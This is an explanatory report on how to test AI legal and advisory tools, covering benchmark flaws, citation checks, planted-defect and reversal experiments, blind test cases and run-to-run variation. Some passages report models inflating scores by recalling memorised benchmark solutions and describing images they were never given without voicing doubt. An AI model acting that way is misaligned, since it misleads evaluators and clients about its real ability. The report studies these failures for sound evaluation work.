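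In October 2025 Vals AI published a test of AI products and lawyers on legal research. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* lists 200 questions, while LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists 210. Law firms and academics marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal products Counsel Stack, Alexi and Midpage scored 81%, 80% and 79% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and a group of lawyers scored 71%. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 80% runs from about 74% to 85%, so the test does not reliably rank the four AI products on accuracy. The legal products averaged 76% for the quality of the authorities they cited, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. Scores were 11 points lower on average for questions that covered several states.

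The largest vendors are missing from these results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be higher than the market average.

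Some of the rise from 42–65% accuracy in 2024 to 79–81% in 2025 probably reflects progress in legal AI, but the two tests had no legal product in common. They also used different questions, and the Stanford researchers counted an answer as accurate only if its citations were sound, whereas Vals scored citations separately. To measure the change, someone would have to put the same questions to the same products again and mark the answers by the same rules.

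Tests of research reports with citations come closer to advisory work, because the system has to write a long document and support each claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The researchers work at PwC, one of the firms whose published reports contained false citations. Their software paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the sentence.

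For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited sentences. A client who clicked a few links in a report from one of these models and saw relevant pages could easily overestimate its accuracy.

When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models confuse facts when combining many sources. If so, giving an advisory tool more documents could make its citations less reliable, and a test with only a few documents would not reveal this. The experiment covered only public web pages, so the effect with private documents needs a separate test.

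The true rates of support may be higher because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support. The judge also gave no credit when it was uncertain. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but replacing experts with a model introduces errors that require a separate correction.

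*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much better results from a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, in which the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The systems differed, as did the methods of pairing claims with sources and judging them, so the results don't show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026.

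### When the answer key is wrong

Reference sets contain errors, and expert review does not remove all of them. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Its answer key is a set of automated tests that check whether a model has solved each problem. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the 500 that passed.

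In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Its o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full set.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function named "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the problem. A reference set would have the same fault if it accepted only "inadequate segregation of duties" and the tool wrote that one person both creates and approves payments. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for work that the problem did not describe. One problem described a single repair, but its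 tests covered three. An advisory reference set has this fault if it includes a weakness that the experts learned about in an interview the tool was not given.

A faulty answer key can also raise the score of a model that has already seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which contained the missing detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the problems or their published solutions from memory. A buyer can reduce this risk by building a reference set from private documents and withholding the answers from the vendor.

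OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later found that about 30% of its 731 public problems were broken too, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

Anyone who maintains a reference set should recheck the evidence wherever the tool and the answer key disagree, and for a random sample of cases where they agree. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. If a buyer corrects the key only where the tool seems to have failed, the corrections can raise the tool's score but never lower it.

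### Why a vendor's accuracy may not carry over

A tool's accuracy figure depends on the mix of tasks it was tested on. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of simple lookups and 45% of questions that call for judgement. If lookups make up 90% of the vendor's test, the tool scores 90%. A buyer who needs lookups only 30% of the time will see 60% accuracy from the same tool. Different task mixes could partly explain a gap like the one between Thomson Reuters' figure and the Stanford result.

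Scores for current models also vary with the questions. On 28 October 2026, Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 75.44% on 262 expert-written immigration questions. The same model scored 88.51% in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers a wide range of published legal reasoning tasks. Percipient's *New Study* (2026), a press release from a legal services firm, reports that nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of one another on document review, but that models differed by as much as 37 points on insurance coverage analysis. A buyer who compared tools only on document review could wrongly conclude that the choice of tool hardly matters.

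Vendors' own tests have further problems. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that its product correctly answered all 200 questions in a practice bar exam. Even if we accept the result, the upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate applies only to exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts in a short passage, whereas a company's files contain duplicates, superseded policies and bad scans. Ivo (2026), which sells a contract-review tool, had lawyers compare the tool's work on 19 real contracts with a practising lawyer's. The tool averaged 4.52 out of 10 and the lawyer 4.56. Real contracts are a better test than exam questions, but 19 are too few to show that the tool and the lawyer are equally good. If the difference between their scores typically varied by 1.5 points from one contract to the next, the margin of error on the average difference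 would be about 0.7 points either way.

Vendors may also count errors differently. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, even when the case was irrelevant.

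Before relying on a vendor's figure, a buyer should ask for the number of cases, the results for each type of task, the definition of an error, and the product's version and date. The version matters because Lexis+ AI's answers changed while the Stanford researchers were testing it. The buyer can then run the tool on their own past files for which experts have already settled the findings. Ten files with 10 known weaknesses each would give a rough detection rate, and a sample of the tool's claims from all ten would give a rough error rate.

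## Experiments with altered evidence

A tool that relies on its prior expectations about companies can still score well on a buyer's past files. Suppose experts have listed 10 weaknesses in a small company's files, seven of which turn up at most small companies. A tool that reports those seven for every small company will match 70% of the list, but the client will get a description of small companies in general.

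Changing the evidence shows whether the tool's findings depend on it. If the tool would have reported a weakness regardless of what it was given, its report is no evidence that the company has that weakness.

### Five tests

The table uses the ledger of 400 large payments again, and the policy that payments above £10,000 need a second signature.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
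| Planted defect | Deletes the second signature from three payments of about £12,000 in a ledger that was in order | The tool reports those three payments | The tool misses them, or says only that approval controls "may be weak" |
| Clean control | Submits the ledger with every signature in place | The tool reports no missing signatures | The tool reports missing signatures |
| Removal of the decisive document | Takes out the ledger and leaves the policy and the board minutes | The tool says it can't assess payment approvals | The tool describes the approvals as if it had read the ledger |
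| Reversal of one fact | Keeps the three unsigned payments but raises the policy's threshold to £100,000 | The finding disappears | The finding stays |
| Change of name or industry alone | Turns a dental practice into a building firm | Findings about payment approval stay the same | The tool adds, drops or re-rates such findings |

The tester should make one change at a time and run each version more than once, since reports on identical files also vary.

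A reversal has to cover every passage that depends on the fact. If the policy now gives £100,000 but the minutes still mention £10,000, the file contradicts itself. Checking whether the tool reports the contradiction, as it should, is also a useful test. According to *Thomson* (2026), FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to the text they are given, has 1,500 questions in which the documents disagree and the model has to point this out. In another 2,400, the text lacks the necessary detail and the right answer is "unknown".

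Changing the industry can also change what counts as a weakness, because builders and dentists follow different regulations. The tester should therefore compare only findings that don't depend on the industry.

### Planting realistic defects

Planting defects that are too obvious makes the tool look better than it is. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) reports a test in which a model searching documents for planted faults found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 changes that reversed a statement's meaning. With only 12 of each, the difference could be due to chance, and most of the absurd insertions repeated one phrase, "dolphin choir". The paper also cites a 2025 study in which the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents.

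*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, uses a language model to screen out planted errors that would be easy to spot. A buyer could ask an accountant to do the screening instead. Screening with the same model that runs the tool would leave mostly errors that the model misses, so the measured detection rate would be too low.

Using real defects avoids the artificiality of made-up ones. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses filings from companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission later took action against for misstatements, and reports that even strong models had limited ability to detect the fraud. Because a model's training data may include accounts of famous frauds, a buyer's own old files with defects that came to light later are safer test material.

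As with a reference set, the detection rate depends on what counts as a match. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), the now obsolete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were good at detecting that a financial statement was inconsistent with the transactions behind it, but much worse at identifying the type of error.

An advisory tool's ratings need a separate check. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers made seven copies of a project, planted one error in each, and had language models mark every copy three times. The unchanged project scored 95%. Only one error lowered the marks substantially: a script that generated random numbers and labelled them as US Geological Survey data. A copy whose paper described an adjustment that the analysis no longer made still scored 90%. An advisory tool could likewise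 mention a serious defect on page 30 of its report and still give an overall rating of "satisfactory".

### Submitting cases that look like live work

A vendor who recognises a test case can have staff check the report before it goes out, or run the case on a more expensive model. Forensic laboratories face a similar problem because their proficiency tests are usually open, meaning analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that these tests differ from ordinary cases in packaging and paperwork, that analysts may behave differently during them, and that the results may overstate accuracy.

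The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes blind test cases into its normal work in six sections, including toxicology and firearms. The centre first studied how evidence normally reaches each section, so that the test cases would look like real ones (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Blind cases test the whole quality system, not only the analyst.

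A buyer can do the same with an advisory tool. An altered copy of a real past file, with its duplicates and bad scans, works better than three tidy PDFs from a fictional company, which would stand out. The tester should upload it through the usual account with the usual kinds of file names. Two nearly identical files could reveal the test, so the tester should upload the clean and altered versions through different users' accounts. The contract can allow test submissions in general without requiring notice of each one. If the file belongs to a client, the client has to agree to its use.

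### Why a 75% detection rate can mislead

Suppose a buyer submits 40 files with a planted defect, such as missing second signatures, and 20 clean controls:

| | Tool reports the defect | Tool does not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect planted | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Clean control | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The tool reported the defect in 30 of the 40 files where it was planted, a detection rate of 75%. But it also reported the defect in 9 of the 20 files that didn't have it, a false-alarm rate of 45%. If it reports the defect in 45% of files regardless of their content, it would have done so in 18 of the 40 planted files without detecting it. In the other 22, it could report the defect only by detecting it, and it did so in 12, or 55%. The general formula for this corrected rate is (D − F) / (1 − F), where D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. It assumes that the tool's tendency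 to report the defect regardless of content is the same in both groups of files.

For the client, the false alarms matter even more. If the tool reviews 100 companies and 20 of them have the defect, it will report the defect at 15 of those 20 (75%) and at 36 of the other 80 (45%). Only 15 of its 51 reports, or 29%, will be right. The client could have put the chance of a defect at 20% before reading the report, so they learn very little from the finding. If the false-alarm rate were also 75%, the chance would stay at 20%.

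Twenty clean controls are also too few. The gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 52 points, so the tool could be anywhere from almost useless to fairly good. With 40 clean controls and the same false-alarm rate, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 48 points.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) planted errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and made other edits that kept the meaning. When asked for a direct verdict, an untuned model flagged harmless edits more often (32%) than planted errors (19%), so its warnings were misleading. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), it flagged 91% of the errors and 13% of the harmless edits. The same training worsened a second method, which translated the text back and compared the two versions. Its detection rate fell from 81% to 65%, and its false alarm rate rose from 26% to 32%.

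A tester can also check individual detections. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, has contributors write ungrammatical sentences to trick models, then correct the error and resubmit the sentence. If the model still reports an error, it was not responding to the real one. The buyer in the example could restore the signatures in the 30 files where the tool reported the defect and count how often the tool still reports it.

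### Experiments on models that follow expectation

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the underlying models in a similar way. It asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one, and some of the documents had been altered. When the document was right and a model's first answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer in 4% to 7% of cases. When the document was false and the first answer was right, they adopted the false value in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases.

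The models followed a document less often when its value was further from their initial answer. For example, GPT-4o initially gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It changed its answer to match documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when they gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

Distrusting a 300 mg dose is sensible, but an extreme value in a company's files may be what the tool needs to report. If a contract allows a customer 300 days to pay and the tool assumes 30, the client won't learn about the problem. The percentages don't apply to advisory tools, because all six models are now out of date and their training data included many of these public facts. Training data usually contains nothing about a private company's contracts except what is typical. But testers should plant some very unusual facts as well as mildly unusual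 ones.

Expectation had a stronger effect in tests with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five leading models of the time counted correctly in all the original images but only 17% of the time in the altered ones, where 76% of their answers gave the number for the unaltered subject. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. A vendor's assurance that it instructs the model to rely only on the documents is therefore not enough to show that the model does so.

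Newer models do better. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 128 questions from the same benchmark. GPT-6 Luna answered 51% correctly, Claude Haiku 5.5 63% and Qwen3.8-27B 75%. The comparison with 2025 is approximate because the set of questions is smaller, but these models still got between a quarter and a half of the answers wrong. Few business documents are as familiar as the Adidas logo, but a standard contract with one altered clause is probably the closest equivalent, so it is a good candidate for the reversal test.

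### Models that describe evidence they never received

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and gave them to models with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. Adding the kind of instructions testers commonly use raised this to 90–100% for most models.

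The researchers then ran four models on six established benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, because the wording of the questions and general knowledge were often enough to find the right answer. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% without seeing an X-ray. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images.

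When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. A model may therefore behave differently when told that evidence is missing, so in a removal test the tester should take out the ledger without mentioning it. This also simulates an upload that fails without anyone noticing.

Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to systems that combine text with images or video, so their results apply most directly to advisory tools that read scans, charts or photographs. The results are also a reason to run the removal test on tools that read only text, but they can't be used to predict its result.

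The removal test cannot establish whether a tool used a document it had. A tool that reports missing signatures without the ledger might still have read the ledger when it was there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares models' answers with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy, because nobody can directly observe whether a model used an image it had. Reversing a fact in the document gives clearer evidence, because a tool that reads the document then gives a different answer from one that guesses.

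### Text-only studies

In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reversed and removed evidence in text. For questions about scientific papers, they prepared several versions of each paper. In one, they changed the fact that decided the answer and every passage that depended on it. In others, they deleted the evidence, paraphrased it, or inserted irrelevant text of similar length.

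They compared a small model before and after distillation, a kind of training in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's output:

| Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the original papers | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Correct answers on the paraphrased papers | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Correct answers after the reversal | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Original answer kept after the reversal, among questions first answered correctly | 20.1% | 35.8% |
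| Correct refusals to answer after the evidence was deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% |

Distillation made the model more accurate on ordinary papers but less responsive to the evidence. The model stayed accurate on paraphrased papers, so editing alone did not make it less responsive. The effect was largest where the model already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. Distillation added about 20 percentage points to the share of answers kept after the evidence was reversed in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and about 5 points in the quarter where it was weakest.

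The model has only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that commercial tools normally use, so the rates are weak evidence about those tools. But the experiment shows that an update can improve a vendor's accuracy score while making the findings depend less on the documents. An ordinary accuracy test would show only the improvement, so a buyer should repeat the reversal test after an update.

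Models can also make the opposite mistake and trust a false document. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models short passages about news events, some of which supported a false answer. For events that GPT-5.1 could have learned about in training, it adopted the false answer in 43% of cases when the prompt let it weigh the passage against its own knowledge. The rate rose to 75% when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability but answer only from the passage or abstain. With true passages, the second prompt lowered accuracy from 92% to 63%, mostly because the model declined to answer. A vendor's instructions can therefore change the results considerably, which is another reason to test the complete tool.

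For events after their training ended, the six models adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers under the first prompt. A company's private affairs are similar, because the model has little knowledge of its own to compare with the file. So we should expect most tools to follow a specific fact in the documents, at least if the file is as short as these passages. But a tool that does so will also repeat an outdated memo. Passing the reversal test shows that the findings respond to the documents, but someone still has to check that the documents are right.

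### Changing the company's name

A name can bias a model's answers toward what is expected of the subject. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered images, the models' accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. A tool might similarly rate a famous bank higher than an unknown one with the same controls.

Changing a company's name may not hide its identity. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes swapping names and other details between companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Language models could still identify the original company from some passages. If a tool's findings stay the same after a name is changed, the tool may have ignored the company's reputation or recognised the company from its products and figures.

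*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) masked transcripts and then asked a model to identify the company, its industry and the date. A buyer can run the same check, and will need to alter more details if the model can name the company. This matters mainly for well-known companies. A model's training data probably includes nothing about a local dental practice, so changing the industry is the more useful test there.

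### Why a client's recognition is weak evidence

Clients often judge a report by whether they recognise their company in it. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed the weakness of this method in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave a personality test to 39 students in his introductory class, and a week later handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

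The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was about 4.3. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. They also rated the personality test highly, and those ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

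The students were right to accept most of the statements, which are true of nearly everyone, but they mistakenly treated this as evidence that the test worked. An advisory report can produce the same effect with statements such as "responsibilities are not always clearly documented" or "the company relies heavily on a few key people". The comparison isn't exact, because a finance director can look up whether three payments lacked signatures, and a student has no such way to check whether he is self-critical. Forer also found that overall ratings were more misleading than judgements on individual statements. Anyone checking a tool should therefore ask the client about specific findings, and whether each would be equally true of a competitor.

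### The blind matching test

Forer's students couldn't compare their sketches with anyone else's. A matching test allows that comparison. The tester takes the tool's reports on five companies, removes everything that identifies the companies, and asks someone who knows all five to match each report to its company.

If the reports are generic, the matcher can only guess. There are five choices for the first report, four for the second, three for the third, two for the fourth and one for the last, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible arrangements. Only one is completely correct, so the probability of getting all five right by chance is 1 in 120, or 0.8%. Partial success is much more likely:

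| Reports matched correctly | Arrangements out of 120 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 45 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% |

Exactly four correct matches are impossible, because the fifth would then also be correct. Three correct matches are weak evidence, since a guesser will get three or more right about 9% of the time. A guesser will get at least three right in each of two rounds with different companies about 0.8% of the time, the same as for one perfect round.

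If a report mentions a warehouse and only one of the companies has one, the matcher can identify that company without using the findings. The five companies should therefore be similar in size and industry, and the matcher should see only the findings, with places, amounts and product names removed. Even then, a perfect score shows only that the findings are specific to each company, and some of them could still be false.

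A poor score can mean that the reports are generic, that the five companies have the same weaknesses, or that the matcher doesn't know the companies well enough. To tell these apart, the tester can ask experts to write their own findings for the same companies and have a second, equally knowledgeable person match those findings to the companies. If the second person succeeds where the first failed, the companies differ in ways that the tool's reports leave out.

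## Repeated runs and stated confidence

If a buyer submits the same ledger twice, the tool may report the three unsigned payments the first time and omit them the second. Someone who sees only one report can't tell which of its findings a second run would repeat. Repeating the run is an easy way to find out, because it doesn't require an answer key or altered files.

### Why identical evidence produces different reports

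A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software that runs the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the next token after "risk rating:" has a 60% chance of being "high" and a 40% chance of being "medium", repeated runs will produce both ratings. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

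In practice the runs still differ. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the way servers group requests (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. That size depends on how many other customers are using the service at the time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

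The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the arithmetic routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the new routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

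*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the answers, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the draws repeatable but doesn't remove these numerical differences. A vendor therefore can't guarantee identical reports just by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed.

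A temperature of zero isn't always the most accurate setting. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and 40% of them had their best overall accuracy at a higher temperature, though the gains were mostly modest.

### Ten runs on the same evidence

The tester submits the same files ten times, using a new session each time. She finishes within a day or two so that the vendor is unlikely to update the tool between runs. She also asks the vendor to turn off any feature that stores results, because a tool that returns a saved report will give the same findings every time.

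Someone then matches the findings by meaning. "Payments over £10,000 lack a second signature" matches "dual authorisation is missing on large payments", but it doesn't match "approval controls need attention". The results might look like this:

| Finding | Runs that report it | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Three payments lack a second signature | 10 of 10 | High in 6, medium in 4 |
| One person both creates and approves suppliers | 7 of 10 | Medium in 7 |
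| Bank reconciliations are late | 1 of 10 | High in 1 |

The client would probably never see the finding about reconciliations, and if she did, she should check the evidence before acting on it. The finding about payments is stable, but its rating varies by chance between runs. An average over all the findings would hide both problems, so the tester should report the counts for each finding.

The tester should also compare the passages that the runs cite. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) did this for models that check device makers' documents against requirements. One requirement was that a glucose meter study test at least two meters, with at least 10 measurements per glucose level on each. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day cited different studies in the same document and reached opposite conclusions, and three more runs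 gave the label "cannot determine". Twelve of the 14 commercial deployments in the experiment changed at least one label between identical requests. The experiment did not measure which labels were correct.

AI data analysis can also vary between runs. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times each on one research question. Some runs led to different conclusions even at a temperature of zero. The researchers recommend repeated runs as standard practice.

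Ten runs still leave some uncertainty. A finding that the tool makes in 74% of runs has about a 5% chance of appearing in all ten, so a finding that appears in all ten could be missing from about a quarter of future reports. A finding that the tool makes in only 10% of runs has a 35% chance of appearing in none of the ten.

If a finding recurs across repeated runs, that is some evidence that it is true. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells security software, tested language models on finding security faults in code and ran each task five times. The models made 158 distinct findings that matched a fault reported by Snyk's own scanner, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that matched nothing, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once. Overall, 86% of the findings that appeared in every run matched a fault reported by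 the scanner, compared with 15% of the rest. These percentages are not accuracy rates, because some of the unmatched findings may be real faults that the scanner misses.

### Agreement on ratings

The share of ratings on which two runs agree overstates the reliability of a tool that gives most items the same rating. If a tool rates nearly everything "medium", two runs will agree on nearly everything even if it assigns its few "high" ratings at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, as it does for experts who mark claims, by accounting for the agreement expected by chance. Here, that is the agreement two runs would reach if each kept its own mix of ratings but assigned them at random.

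The table compares a real case with an invented one. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers ran GPT-5.4 twice under the same conditions to decide which of 1,131 research records to keep for a review. In the invented case, a tool rates each of 100 findings as high risk or not.

| | GPT-5.4 keeps the record | Invented tool rates the finding high |
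|---|---|---|
| Both runs | 454 | 1 |
| First run only | 39 | 4 |
| Second run only | 55 | 4 |
| Neither run | 583 | 91 |
| Raw agreement | 91.7% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.6% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The raw agreement is almost the same, but the invented tool's "high" ratings are nearly useless, because only one of the nine findings rated "high" in at least one run was rated "high" in both. Totals can also mislead. GPT-5.4 kept 493 records in the first run and 509 in the second, so comparing only the totals would have hidden 94 changed decisions.

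With ten runs, the tester can calculate kappa for each of the 45 pairs and take the average. She should also publish the raw counts, because when almost every rating is the same, chance agreement is close to 100% and one or two differences can push kappa to zero or below. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) shows this problem with a related measure, which fell below zero for the models on which the human raters agreed most.

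Kappa works for ratings of a fixed list of items but not for the findings in an open-ended report, because nobody can count the findings that neither run made. The tester can instead double the number of shared findings and divide by the total number of findings in the two reports, a measure known as F1. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a tax-law expert compared two runs of a model on the same court judgments, and the F1 for the legal issues was 78.3%. At that F1, two advisory reports with 60 findings each would share about 47.

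Stability varies so much that a figure for one tool or task is a poor guide to another. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on a test of conversation quality gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in 94% of cases on a different scoring task. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a model answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, and its answers varied more on questions that required an evaluation than on questions about what data the paper had used. An advisory tool's ratings may likewise vary more than the facts it bases them on.

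### Reworded instructions and reordered documents

A vendor can pass the ten-run test by making the software repeatable, without making the tool more reliable. If ten runs would otherwise have produced "high" six times and "medium" four times, the software now prints the same one of those two answers every time.

Small changes that shouldn't matter can reveal this. The tester might replace "List the weaknesses in payment controls" with "What is wrong with how this company approves payments?", or upload the ledger last instead of first. She should make ten runs with each change and compare them with the ten ordinary runs, which show how much the findings vary without any change. Suppose the payments finding appears in all ten ordinary runs but in only four of the ten with the ledger last. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time, so the order probably matters. A drop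 from ten to eight could easily be chance.

A tool can give the same answer to five wordings of a question and still be wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes confident errors that at least one equivalent wording corrects from those that no rewording corrects, so rewording won't expose every error.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used disagreement between runs to score each answer. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed might have produced a different answer.

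The method begins by asking the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on. A second model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "three" and "there are three such payments" go together. The last step is to calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

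Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The main version of the method calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. A simpler version needs only the answers. It uses the share of answers in each group as p(c) and performs about as well.

Suppose a tester asks the tool ten times how many payments above £10,000 lack a second signature. The tool answers "three" in seven runs, "four" in two and "none" in one. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). It would be 2.30, the maximum, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical, even if they were all false.

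Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

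For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked those questions again. A tester could treat the claims in an advisory report the same way. But the main tests, unlike advisory work, left out the passages that contained the answers, because models given those passages made too few errors to study. The results therefore describe models that answer from memory.

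Later tests have been less encouraging. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tried the method on seven sets of questions, including some on financial texts and handwritten cheques. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.62, so on several sets the method was no better than chance. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers had all their sampled answers in one group, which makes the entropy zero.

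Part of this decline may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity and did not check whether each implied the other, so two answers that differed only in an amount could end up in the same group. On their financial summaries, the standard method scored 0.492, while a score that used degrees of similarity instead of groups reached 0.750 on the same answers. The grouping had hidden real differences between them. On two other sets, however, the similarity-based score stayed below 0.55.

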